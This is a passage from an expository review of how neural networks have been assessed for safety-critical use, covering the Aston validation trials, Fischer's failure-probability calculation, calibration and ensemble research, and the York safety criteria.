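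The more technical findings concerned unfamiliar data. The developers' error bars did not generalise well to new data. Questar tended to classify novel inputs as wakefulness and did not monitor for them, so a recording fault could look like a waking patient. Nobody had tested whether different EEG recorders gave different readings. The training data came only from healthy young women, on the grounds that age, sex and health did not affect the relevant features of the signal. Paven counted this as good use of prior knowledge, but also found that the team had documented its prior knowledge poorly. The product was for people with suspected sleep disorders, so its reliability for them depended heavily on that assumption about age, sex and health.

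Paven thought the developers should have treated Questar as safety-critical, although it only advised clinicians. People with sleep disorders are often drowsy during the day, and a missed diagnosis could leave someone driving in that state.

The second project was at a much earlier stage. Aston itself was working with SAGEM, a manufacturer of engine management systems, on a network to help set ignition timing. Existing systems used look-up tables that engineers filled in by tuning an engine by hand. The engineers typically divided each input, such as speed or load, into 16 bands, measured only some of the combinations and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between the results. The network was meant to replace the straight lines with a smooth surface.

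The assessors found good technical work, including a thorough study of error bars, but the team had not ranked its requirements. An engine's settings involve trade-offs between performance, emissions, fuel economy and driveability. Without this ranking, the team had no firm basis for choosing the error function that training would minimise. Findings from the early data analysis were scattered through notebooks, and the assessors had difficulty tracing design features back to requirements.

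The team had also assumed, without checking, that the noise in the data followed a bell curve of the same width everywhere. If the noise at high engine speeds were twice as large as assumed, error bars meant to contain 95% of the true values there would contain only about 68%.

### How much the trials could show

Nabney and colleagues concluded that developers who work methodically and test properly should be able to validate a network with "an effectiveness comparable to conventional software". Paven expected the process to be at least as stringent. They attributed the poor specifications and documentation to the newness of the technology, the lack of standards and the amount of development being done by academics. They also noted that plenty of conventional software is badly specified and documented, and that control engineers already rely on rules of thumb and wide safety margins.

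The trials showed that the guidelines could be applied to real projects, and assessors using them found specific weaknesses that an ordinary software assessment might have missed, such as the untested noise assumption and the lack of novelty detection. The trials did not establish how effective the method is, because the group did not assess a conventional program for comparison and reported no later record of failures that would show what the assessors had overlooked. The engine project had only demonstrated feasibility on part of its problem, so it could hardly test the guidelines for integration or operation.

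The choice of projects probably also helped. Nabney and colleagues described the lead engineers as two of the UK's leading developers of neural network applications, and took their approval as a sign that others would accept the process. Aston had also written the guidelines it was testing on its own engine project. A less skilled team with no connection to the guidelines would have been a harder test.

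If Questar's 7,200 samples were independent and every answer was correct, they would support a failure probability of at most about 1 in 2,400 with 95% confidence. But if each sample was one second of sleep, they cover only two hours of recording, and neighbouring seconds are likely to be similar, so they provide less evidence than independent samples would. The correct answers were also uncertain, since Paven noted that 80% agreement between two clinicians counted as very good. Testing against such judgements can show that a network performs about as well as an expert, but it cannot establish the very low failure rates required at high SILs.

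The group acknowledged that some rules had no quantitative test. For these, the assessor could check only that developers had followed accepted practice, which Nabney and colleagues considered undesirable at the highest levels of integrity. The group also acknowledged that there were few, if any, useful tests of data quality, even though the whole approach depended on it. Six years later, Kurd and Kelly still found "a complete absence of analytical certification methods" for neural networks. The Aston method had not tried to provide such methods because it was mainly statistical.

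Nabney and colleagues had not yet worked out how to connect their assessments to SILs. They expected neural networks to suit safety cases, because both involve probabilities. But an assessor would first need a way to derive a failure probability for the whole system from the error bars on individual predictions. Paven had sketched a method in an appendix, and Fischer (1997) worked on the problem in a second thesis funded by Lloyd's Register.

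## Fischer's failure probability for a neural network

Fischer's thesis, which has the same title as Paven's, is mostly about checking training data, but in one chapter Fischer tries to build a safety case for neural network software. Fischer argues that an assessor can compute the probability that a network will fail and then match the result to a SIL.

Lloyd's Register divided the work behind a safety case into eight activities. Fischer took on three of them for the network: identifying hazards, estimating their probability, and comparing the result with the required level. Experts on the surrounding system were to set that level. The chapter uses "hazards" to mean sources of prediction error, such as unfamiliar inputs and sparse or noisy training data, rather than dangerous states of the equipment. The method therefore works only if someone has already analysed the equipment's hazards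 and turned each one into a numerical limit.

### The failure integral

Suppose a network estimates a quantity t, such as a pressure, from sensor readings x, and the equipment is dangerous whenever t exceeds a limit. Values below the limit form the normal region and values above it the failure region. If the error bars around an estimate extend into the failure region, the system can raise an alarm. Fischer was concerned with undetected failures, in which the error bars lie entirely in the normal region while the true value lies in the failure region.

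For a single input, Fischer assumed that the true value follows a normal distribution, the usual bell curve, centred on the network's estimate and as wide as the error bars imply. The share of the curve beyond the limit is the probability of failure for that input. Since some inputs are more common than others, the overall probability weights each input by its density p(x):

P(failure) = ∫ P(t > limit | x) p(x) dx

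The formula is broader than the definition because it also counts inputs whose error bars cross the limit, which would trigger an alarm. To count only undetected failures, an assessor would have to exclude those inputs. With 95% error bars, each remaining input has at most a 2.5% chance of failure if the error model is right. Including the inputs that trigger an alarm makes the estimate more cautious.

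Fischer suggested estimating p(x) with a mixture model, which is a weighted sum of bell curves. It resembles the density estimate in Bishop's novelty detection but uses far fewer curves than there are training examples. An iterative algorithm fits the curves' positions, widths and weights to the data.

Standard numerical integration is too slow when there are many inputs, so Fischer proposed a Monte Carlo estimate. The assessor picks N points uniformly at random from the input space, multiplies the failure probability at each point by the density there, averages the products and multiplies by the volume of the space. The random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A computer can generate as many points as the assessor wants, but more points don't correct a wrong error model or density.

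The last step is to look up the result in the SIL table. This treats every input as a demand on the safety function, which may not be appropriate. Suppose the network has to detect when the equipment has entered the failure region, which happens for 1 input in 1,000, and it fails to do so for 3 inputs in 100,000. Measured over all inputs, that failure rate falls in the SIL 4 range. But the network misses 3% of the cases it should detect, which is only SIL 1.

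### Four ways of computing error bars

The result depends heavily on the error bars. Fischer described four ways of computing them.

Stacked generalisation measures a network's error on examples it has not seen. The developer removes one training example, trains a network on the rest and records its error on the missing example. After repeating this for every example, the developer trains another network to predict the size of the error from the input and its distance and direction from the nearest training example. This accounts for gaps in the data, but the developer has to train a separate network for each example, and the system has to store the whole training set and search it for each new input.

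The method of statistical moments needs only one extra network. It is trained on the same inputs as the first to predict the squares of the first network's errors, so it learns to predict their variance. But if the first network has overfitted, its errors on the training data are too small, and so are the error bars. The second network also has no more information than the first where data are sparse.

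Bayesian training considers a whole distribution of plausible weights instead of one set. The variance of the output is then

σ² = 1/β + gᵀH⁻¹g

The first term is the noise in the targets. The second is the uncertainty in the weights. Here g measures how strongly the output responds to each weight, and H measures how sharply the training error rises when the weights change. Sparse data leave the weights loosely determined, which widens the error bars. This version leaves out noise in the inputs and assumes the noise in the targets is normally distributed and equally large everywhere.

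The fourth method, the perturbation model, handles input noise by tracing small errors through the network. If a sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the output rises by 3 for each unit of the input, the sensor adds an error of about 0.15 to the output. The method can also include errors in the weights, but it works only if all the errors are small and the sensors' noise levels are known.

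Fischer acknowledged that no existing method covered every source of error, but argued that developers could deal with missing or contradictory data before computing the error bars. The thesis left guidance on which method to choose and a trial of the whole calculation on an industrial example for later work.

### How the error model changes the answer

Suppose the network's estimate is 1.2, the limit is 2.0 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. The limit is four standard deviations away, and the probability of exceeding it is about 0.00003, which is in the SIL 4 range. The table shows how other assumptions change the result for the same estimate:

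| Error model | Standard deviation | Probability of exceeding the limit | SIL range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.2 | 0.00003 | 4 |
| Normal, with the sensor noise above added | 0.25 | 0.0007 | 3 |
| Normal | 0.3 | 0.004 | 2 |
| Heavier tails (Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom) | 0.2 | 0.002 | 2 |

In every row, error bars of two standard deviations stay below 2.0, so there would be no alarm. If the true standard deviation is 0.3 instead of 0.2, failure is about 120 times as likely as the assessor believes. Even an 8% underestimate of the standard deviation is enough to move the failure probability out of the SIL 4 range. To measure the standard deviation to within 8% with 95% confidence, an assessor would need about 300 recorded errors from similar conditions.

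The case in the last row of the table is harder to guard against, because the standard deviation is correct and only the shape of the curve differs. The range within two standard deviations of the estimate contains 95.4% of true values under the normal curve and 95.1% under the heavier-tailed one, so both would pass the usual check that 95% error bars contain about 95% of the true values.

Fischer recommended a more sensitive check, which plots the network's errors against those expected from a normal distribution. In a demonstration with 100 training points from a noisy sine wave, the plot clearly showed when a network was undertrained or working outside its training range. But 100 normally distributed errors would include, on average, only 0.003 that lie more than four standard deviations above the mean, so a plot of that size contains almost no direct evidence about the part of the curve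 that determines the SIL.

The failure probability also depends on the input density. Suppose that the estimate is 1.2 for 99% of inputs and 1.5 for the other 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 throughout. The overall failure probability is about 0.00009, just inside the SIL 4 range. If the second group makes up 2% of inputs in service, the probability rises to about 0.00016, which is SIL 3. Inputs like those in the second group may be poorly represented in the training data. Fischer's revised guidelines noted that data from failure modes is hard to collect because operators need to keep a plant stable.

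Fischer concluded that the estimate was "better founded than the estimates associated with traditional software". This is partly true, because a network with error bars comes with a formula for how likely it is to be wrong on a given input, which an ordinary program lacks, and the formula's assumptions are explicit enough to criticise. But the estimate depends on those assumptions being right. Small mistakes in them matter a great deal at the failure probabilities required for SIL 4, and Questar's error bars had already proved unreliable on new data.

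### Testing without an error model

A tester can avoid both the error model and the density estimate by running the system on realistic demands and counting failures. As with any software, showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, since 0.9999^30,000 is just under 5%. For 99% confidence, it takes about 46,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a stricter table from IEC 61508. The table lists 30,000 demands for SIL 3 and 300,000 for SIL 4 because it uses the lower end of each level's range of failure probabilities.

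Testing would quickly expose the mistaken standard deviation in the example above. With a true failure probability of 0.004, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure within 800 demands.

The figure of 30,000 assumes that the demands are independent and that the failure probability stays the same throughout. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) listed two more assumptions in *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability*: the tester selects each demand with the same probability as in real use, and always recognises a failure. The result applies only to the version tested.

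Daniels and Tudor considered these assumptions unrealistic for most software. They gave the example of a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run, which would pass 65,535 tests and then fail. Another of their examples, a program that mishandles 29 February, could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, does not accept failure rates derived from software levels, so in aviation Fischer's comparison with "traditional" estimates is a weak test.

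The example of the counter does not apply to a fixed feed-forward network, which keeps no memory of earlier inputs, although the code around it might keep some. The calendar example applies because a network can also encounter conditions that never arose during testing. Successive inputs, such as camera frames, are also rarely independent.

### Combining prior evidence with operating data

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) combines testing with evidence from development for classifiers that do not change once in use. It defines a network's generalisation error as the probability that the network misclassifies an input in service. If each input is a demand, this is the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. Like Fischer's integral, this measure weights inputs by how often they occur, but it counts actual mistakes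 instead of deriving their probability from error bars.

Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Bishop and colleagues introduced. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a complete prior distribution, which specifies how plausible every possible failure probability is before testing. An assessor can rarely justify so much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, and takes the least favourable result across all prior distributions consistent with that statement.

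Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a larger value p. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly ε if the assessor is right and just above p if not. After n demands without a failure, the confidence is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With θ = 0.9, ε = 1 in 100,000 and p = 1 in 10,000, reaching 95% confidence takes about 8,300 demands instead of 30,000. With θ = 0.5 it takes about 33,000, so prior evidence this weak does not reduce the testing needed.

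The result therefore depends on justifying θ. Zhao and colleagues used formal verification of robustness as an example of evidence for it. This verification proves that the network's answer stays the same within a small distance of a given input. They imagined the possible inputs as equally likely points on a line, with verified stretches around the known examples. If those stretches cover all but a fraction ε of the line, the failure probability is at most ε, provided that the verification tool is correct and every point in a stretch has the same correct answer as the example. The doubt about these conditions is 1 − θ. Zhao and colleagues had no rigorous way to quantify it, and they expected assessors to need expert judgement and past experience. They also listed the assumptions of independent demands and unchanging conditions of use as open problems.

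Two papers from August 2026 examine those problems. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car and can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. If no failures occur, it makes no difference whether the records distinguish between the two types, but after a single failure it can make a very large difference. In one scenario, an assessor who took the types into account needed about 10 trillion further successes to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignored them. If the assessor could not rule out that one type of failure was practically impossible, no number of successes was enough.

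Salako and Muhammad also allowed for doubt about whether demands were independent. As successes accumulated, confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero, because a long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy. It can also be hard to recognise a failure. With the monitor, for example, if the car brakes and no accident follows, someone has to work out what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulation.

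Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, objected to using a single failure probability for a component whose performance depends on its surroundings. Their method divides the conditions of use into situations, such as rain at night, and estimates a failure probability for each. It then weights the estimates by how often the situations occur, which is a version of Fischer's integral with a list of situations in place of the density. Each estimate has an uncertainty of W/(n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is usually 2, so the uncertainty falls from 100% with no observations to 2% after 98. In a test on an object detector for road scenes, the method exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a pooled estimate had hidden. But it assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation, so it could still miss an important condition that isn't on the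 list.

### Calibration in recent neural networks

Fischer's method also requires calibration, meaning that the uncertainty a network outputs matches how often it is wrong. Networks that predict quantities still output this uncertainty as error bars. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues warned in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) that error bars can contain the right share of true values on average without being reliable for each input. For example, error bars that contain the true value in all of the easiest 90% of cases but only half of the rest still have 95% coverage. They compared common measures of calibration on 26 datasets and found that the measures often disagreed about the same predictions, so a developer could pick whichever one made a network look best.

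The closest modern test of Fischer's assumption comes from weather forecasting. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict wind speeds at 124 weather stations in the UK. Each forecast was a normal curve, cut off at zero because wind speed cannot be negative. They trained the same network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training, and tested the results on 15 months of later data. All 100 networks were well calibrated overall and had similar accuracy. But for winds above 12.5 metres per second, some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly miscalibrated, and the standard checks did not show which networks had the problem.

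That threshold was exceeded about 2.5% of the time in the training data. A SIL 4 claim concerns events hundreds of times rarer, so there would be far less data to check the curve against. Wessel and colleagues reduced the average miscalibration for strong winds by 49% by giving those winds extra weight in training. All 100 versions of a more flexible type of network, which did not assume a normal curve, were still miscalibrated for extreme winds.

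A classifier outputs a probability for each category, and it is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Earlier deep networks tended to be overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar kinds of images, which is usually the safer mistake. A simple rescaling of outputs after training cut one network's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.4 to 1.6 percentage points. On severely distorted images, the same correction made another network's calibration worse.

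In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic changes, such as a hospital using a different scanner. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Calibration was best when they averaged several networks, each started from a large pretrained model. But methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often worsened it under the original ones, so a developer may have to choose which conditions matter more.

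*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked large language models how confident they were in their answers to 200 multiple-choice questions. Two models scored better than the human tester on a standard measure of calibration that also rewards accuracy, but newer models were not always better than older ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found large differences between companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave an average confidence of about 98% for nearly all its answers but was right about 82% of the time, so it was wrong about nine times as often as its stated confidence implied. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

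## The York safety criteria of 2003

Aston's guidelines and Fischer's calculation judged a network mainly by how often and how badly it was wrong. Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, of the University of York, thought this was insufficient for a network whose output could directly cause harm. They accepted that error bars can help engineers deal with uncertain outputs, but objected that the network remained a black box, with no satisfactory way to analyse its overall behaviour. They wanted white-box analysis, which reasons from a network's internal structure, and in 2003 they proposed four criteria for judging whether a network is safe.

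### Rodvold's development process

Kurd and Kelly complained that many lifecycles for neural networks had no place for hazard analysis, citing Rodvold's 1999 conference paper, *A Software Development Process Model for Artificial Neural Networks in Critical Applications*. They gave a fuller criticism in *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (2007), written with Austin, who had written the 1995 diagnosis with Morgan. According to the 2007 paper, Rodvold's process begins with a complete specification, has developers document every phase, and concentrates on properties such as memory use and running time.

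They called the complete specification "highly idealistic" because people turn to learning when they know little about the required behaviour at the start, a conclusion the Aston group had already reached. They also objected that documents and memory limits do not constrain what a network learns.

A developer could follow such a process faithfully without asking which wrong outputs could hurt someone. Suppose a network estimates the pressure in a boiler and meets its targets for average accuracy, memory and speed. It is still dangerous if its few large errors all occur at high pressure. Hazard analysis would lead the developer to check for errors there.

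Some earlier work did include hazard analysis. *Redes Neurais Artificiais em Sistemas Críticos quanto à Segurança* (Comerlato, 2002), a thesis from Rio de Janeiro, describes requirements that Bedford, Morgan and Austin published in 1996 for a certification standard. Bedford and colleagues suggested HAZOP, with its guide words, and failure modes and effects analysis, which is FMECA without the ranking. Chambers later extended both methods for AI. Analysts would work out how the modules that feed the network could fail, what values it would then receive and what it would do with them. They would also list the outputs that could cause a hazard and look for inputs that produce them. Bedford and colleagues recognised that this requires information about how the network operates, so developers would have to plan for it from the start. Comerlato noted that they gave no reasons for choosing these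 two methods.

### Diverse networks and shared errors

Kurd and Kelly also rejected ensembles as a basis for safety. An ensemble combines differently trained networks by averaging or voting, as in the experiment by Partridge and Yates. Comerlato described a method by Partridge in which developers train more networks than they need and keep a set whose members tend to make different mistakes.

In one of Partridge's trials, six networks had to decide whether the distance between two points was greater than a given length. Five multi-layer perceptrons were each right in about 98% of 10,000 random cases, and a radial basis function network was right in 85%. The answers were more reliable when more of the networks agreed:

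| Networks in agreement | Share of cases | Correct when they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 81% | 100% |
| At least five | 96% | 99.95% |
| A majority | 98.8% | 99.45% |

Voting hardly increased the number of correct answers. The majority was right in about 98.26% of cases, and the best single network in 98.24%. But voting reduced the number of wrong answers given without warning, from about 176 for the best network to about 54, with ties in another 120 cases. A tie is much safer than a wrong answer if the system can respond by raising an alarm or asking a person.

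Kurd, Kelly and Austin acknowledged that ensembles had reached very low error rates, but said this was not a safety argument, since each member was still a black box. An error rate doesn't show which inputs the ensemble gets wrong. If Partridge's networks were part of a collision warning system, 54 errors might not matter at long range but could be fatal just before a collision.

This objection applies strongly to an average error rate but less to a rate of dangerous failures, which is what a SIL specifies. Partridge's six networks made no mistakes in the roughly 8,100 cases where they all agreed. If those cases were typical of real use, they would show with 95% confidence that a unanimous answer is wrong less than once in 2,700 cases. Such a bound could form part of the safety argument for a system that acted only on unanimous answers, provided it had a safe way to handle the other 19% of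 cases.

Ensembles have a further weakness, which is that their members often make the same mistakes. Suppose n networks each predict a quantity with errors of standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The standard deviation of the error in the average prediction is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If each network's error has a standard deviation of σ = 0.2, averaging ten networks reduces it to 0.063 when their errors are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, it falls only to 0.148, and adding more networks cannot bring it below 0.141.

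The same problem affects voting. If three networks each err independently on 2% of inputs, a majority vote is wrong on about 0.12%. But if half of each network's errors occur on inputs that all three get wrong, the vote is wrong on about 1%.

Software engineers already knew about this problem from ordinary programs. Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that these programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

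Recent measurements show that neural networks share errors too. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten types of network on classifying the pixels of hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. The sets of pixels that any two networks got wrong overlapped by 0.471 on average, and by 0.537 among the four most accurate networks. In one run, all ten networks misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and 83% of the wrong labels for those pixels confused one particular class with another. Voting would have produced a confident wrong answer for most of them, so unanimity was a much less reliable sign of a correct answer than in Partridge's trial.

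Models from different developers may not be independent either. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), which reports on 17 models that answer questions about images, the correlation between models' errors was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but shared errors clearly contributed, because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

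*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If this holds generally, ensembles will offer less protection as their members improve. Engineers are still working on ensembles, though, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes new measures of reliability for groups of object detectors.

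### Process and product evidence

Researchers at York and Aston disagreed about the value of process evidence. Kurd, Kelly and Austin, at York, called it weak and wrote that standards were moving towards excluding it. They would accept it only with an explanation of how a particular step dealt with a particular safety concern. As an example of relying on it too much, they cited the 1996 proposal by Bedford, Morgan and Austin, so Austin was criticising his own earlier work. They said many of the proposal's requirements concerned team management and coding methods, without a clear explanation of how these made the network's behaviour safer.

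This was a little harsh, because in Comerlato's summary the 1996 proposal also required an independent team to investigate the network's behaviour across the whole input space, including the values it would receive when other modules failed. Bedford and colleagues thought testing deserved more weight for networks than for ordinary software. They considered it more reasonable to assume that a network would behave similarly between test cases, because it adds up weighted inputs while a program moves between discrete states.

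Nabney and colleagues held that process and product evidence complement each other and that neither is sufficient alone. They had good reason to think so about neural networks, because what a test result shows depends on how the developers obtained it. If they train 200 networks and report the best score on the test set, it will probably be too optimistic, and an assessor cannot discover this by examining the chosen network. The assessor needs records of the development process to interpret the product evidence. But the York researchers were right that good records do not make a network safe, since a careful team can still train one that fails in a dangerous situation.

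Kurd and Kelly wrote in 2003 that process and product arguments might be "closely coupled" for neural networks, and that a safety case for a highly critical use would need both analysis and testing. They disagreed with Aston mainly about which product evidence to use. Aston relied on statistical tests, whereas York also wanted to show from a network's internal structure why its behaviour was safe.

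The York researchers complained that a typical neural network's function is spread across its weights in a way that nobody can understand. The network is not literally a black box, because anyone with access to it can read the weights and calculate its output.

### The four criteria

Kurd and Kelly presented their criteria in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a safety-critical setting. In the boxes around it, they require developers to state which type of network they are using, and to use one only where conventional software cannot provide the same advantages. "Acceptably safe" means that the network satisfies the four criteria, which appear as goals underneath. Each has a hollow diamond below it because Kurd and Kelly left the detailed supporting arguments for later work.

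In 2007, Kurd, Kelly and Austin added a summary of the main faults that each criterion should address, and the failure modes, or ways in which the resulting failures appear:

| Criterion | Faults | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| The network's function is correctly mapped | A weight has a wrong value; the structure cannot learn the function; a unit activates at the wrong time; a connection is missing or misplaced | A valid input gives a potentially hazardous output; the output jumps during a series of inputs |
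| Behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Learning makes a safe output hazardous; new units exceed the memory limit; internal changes slow the response; the network fails to learn its examples | An input that was safe before now gives a potentially hazardous output; memory overflows; the response is late; learning takes too long |
| The network tolerates faults in its inputs | An input is outside the valid range | The output is potentially hazardous, missing or outside a safe region |
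| The network does not create hazardous outputs | Any fault in the network, for any input | As for input faults |

A hypothetical network that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes can illustrate the criteria. Its inputs are the person's blood glucose, the amount of carbohydrate in the next meal and the time since the last dose. Separate code keeps every recommendation between 0 and 10 units. Too much insulin can make blood glucose dangerously low, and too little can leave it dangerously high.

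#### Correct mapping

In 2003, the first criterion required the network to learn the relationship between inputs and outputs "correctly", meaning that it matched the target function, the one developers want the network to learn. The 2007 version replaced "correctly" with "safely", meaning that developers have removed or controlled the hazards in the relationship. If the ideal dose is 4 units and the network recommends 3.8, the answer is incorrect but probably safe. If blood glucose is already too low, at 3.5 mmol/L, and no meal is planned, a recommendation of 6 units is both incorrect and unsafe.

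The criterion also covers sudden jumps in output, such as a recommended dose that rises from 3 units to 8 when the glucose reading goes from 9.9 to 10.0. Each dose might look plausible on its own, but such a small change in glucose cannot justify the difference.

Kurd and Kelly suggested supporting this criterion with decompositional analysis, which examines individual units and weights. Ideally, developers would choose a structure in which each weight has a meaning. An analyst could then find the part of the insulin network that lowers the dose when glucose is low and check that no other part can outweigh it.

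The alternative is to infer the function from the network's outputs, as in sensitivity analysis, which changes one input slightly and measures the effect. Kurd and Kelly considered this insufficient because it treats the network as a black box. In the insulin example, sensitivity analysis would reveal the jump at 10.0 only if the tester happened to try values on both sides of it.

The list of faults also depends on being able to analyse the network part by part. It defines a faulty parameter as one whose wrong value contributes to a hazardous function. In an ordinary network, many weights contribute to every output, and a different combination of weights could produce almost the same function. An analyst who finds a dangerous dose would usually have no basis for attributing it to one weight.

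#### Predictable and repeatable behaviour

The second criterion is mainly about networks that keep learning. It applies to the relationship between inputs and outputs, so the weights may change as long as the behaviour stays safe. Learning something new must not make the network forget what it already handled correctly.

Suppose the insulin network learns from each patient's results. During an infection, a patient may need more insulin than usual, and the network gradually raises its recommendation for a typical breakfast from 5 units to 8. When the patient recovers, 8 units is an overdose. The network has adapted as its designers intended, but an input that used to produce a safe recommendation now produces a hazardous one.

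The proposed evidence was an argument that learning stays within constraints, which developers would identify through hazard analysis. For breakfast doses, one constraint might be that learning can move the recommendation at most 1 unit from a value that a clinician has approved.

Kurd and Kelly also mentioned the option of allowing learning during development but not after deployment. A fixed network that gives the same output for the same input satisfies most of this criterion automatically. But it loses the ability to adapt, which is one of the reasons for using a network. They recognised this as a trade-off between safety and performance, and warned that too many constraints could make a network less useful.

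#### Faults in the inputs

The third criterion requires a network to remain safe when it receives faulty data, including training examples that do not represent the desired function. The network should either detect and suppress such inputs or ensure that its outputs and weights remain in a safe state. Kurd and Kelly treated the criterion as optional because some applications may be able to rule out faulty inputs in other ways. They suggested, as one form of evidence, a gating network, which receives data only from a specified region of the input space.

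A simple range check will catch a glucose reading entered as 55 instead of 5.5. A sensor stuck at 12 when the true value is 3.5 is much more dangerous, because 12 is an ordinary reading and would pass the check. The network could then recommend several units of insulin, a dose that would be correct for a reading of 12 but could seriously harm this patient.

The criterion does not cover this case, since Kurd and Kelly defined a fault as an input outside the specified set. Bishop's novelty detection would probably miss it too, because the training data would contain many readings near 12. The system would need more information, such as readings from a second sensor or recent readings from the first. A reading that hasn't changed at all for an hour is suspicious even if its value is normal.

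#### Hazardous outputs

The fourth criterion is that the network must not produce a hazardous output, whatever the quality of the input. Kurd and Kelly suggested limits on the output, a separate monitor, or a "guarded network", which receives all the data while a monitor checks that its behaviour does not depart too far from expectations. Black-box evidence can be enough for this criterion, because an engineer can verify a limit on the output without understanding the network.

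In the insulin system, the upper limit blocks a recommendation of 40 units but not one of 6 units for a patient whose glucose is 3.5. The lower limit allows a dose of 0 for a patient whose glucose is dangerously high. No fixed range can prevent both errors, because whether a dose is hazardous depends on the patient's condition.

### Does the last criterion restate the top goal?

The fourth criterion can seem to restate the top goal. If a network never creates a hazardous output, and a missing or late output counts as hazardous, it is hard to see what else safety would require. The other three criteria would then be ways of achieving the fourth and should appear below it in the diagram, not beside it.

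Kurd and Kelly defined a hazardous output as any output "outside a specified set or target function". If the specified set is the range from 0 to 10 units, the criterion is easy to check but allows the dangerous dose of 6 units. Using the target function instead rules out that dose, but checking the criterion then requires the same evidence as the first criterion. Kurd and Kelly acknowledged that the two criteria rest on similar arguments.

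There is still a practical reason to keep them separate: an argument about a network's internal structure could contain a mistake, and a simple output limit would work even if it did. The fourth criterion is most useful when read narrowly, as a requirement for protection that does not depend on understanding the network, though on that reading it is clearly not enough on its own.

Because "acceptably safe" means satisfying the four criteria, the diagram gives a reviewer no independent standard for judging whether the criteria are complete. Kurd, Kelly and Austin tried to address completeness through their lists of faults and failure modes, but their summary has no separate entry for unrepresentative training data, which the Aston group had treated as a flaw in the "program" itself. If nobody collected data from pregnant patients, the insulin network could give them the wrong doses even though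 every input was valid and the structure could learn the right function. The first criterion would cover the resulting failure, but the list of faults would not lead an analyst to its cause.

### What if nobody knows the target function?

The first criterion originally required a comparison with a target function, but the diagram allows networks only where conventional software cannot offer the same advantages. Kurd, Kelly and Austin described one of the main advantages as the ability to learn tasks for which nobody can write a complete specification. For such tasks, the assessor has no full target function to compare the network with. Training examples show the correct output for certain inputs, but safety often depends on how the network handles the inputs between them.

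The York researchers argued that a network could be safe without performing the whole target function. The 2003 diagram allowed a network to satisfy the target function "partially or completely", as long as developers had identified and controlled all the hazards of the part it performed. In 2007, Kurd, Kelly and Austin called this approach "partial-but-safe" and said that certification could be based on it, because it may be impossible to tell whether a network has learned the complete function. The change from "correctly" to "safely" fits this approach.

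This approach works well when dangerous behaviour is easier to describe than ideal behaviour. Clinicians may be unable to write a formula for the perfect insulin dose, but they can require the network never to recommend insulin when glucose is below 4, never to raise the dose when glucose falls and nothing else changes, and to refer unusual cases to a doctor. These rules do not require a complete target function, and an analyst could try to prove that the network obeys them.

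But the rules also allow many dangerous recommendations. If glucose is 8, the meal is small and the right dose is 2 units, a recommendation of 9 units could satisfy every rule and still cause a dangerous fall in glucose. To exclude it, clinicians would have to set an acceptable range of doses for each combination of inputs. Those ranges are a rough version of the target function, and the network would choose a more precise dose within them. This may still be worthwhile, but it requires people to already know a good deal about the answer.

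Such knowledge doesn't help much for some tasks. When a network detects pedestrians in camera images, the output "no pedestrian" is hazardous only if a pedestrian is there, which is exactly what the network is supposed to determine. A partial function could be safe only if the system reliably recognised inputs outside the part it had learned and had a safe alternative, such as slowing down.

The partial-but-safe approach suits problems where experts can write useful rules before training and check them again afterwards. Kurd and Kelly designed their lifecycle to satisfy the criteria in this way, using hybrid networks whose structure encodes such rules.

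## The York lifecycle for hybrid networks

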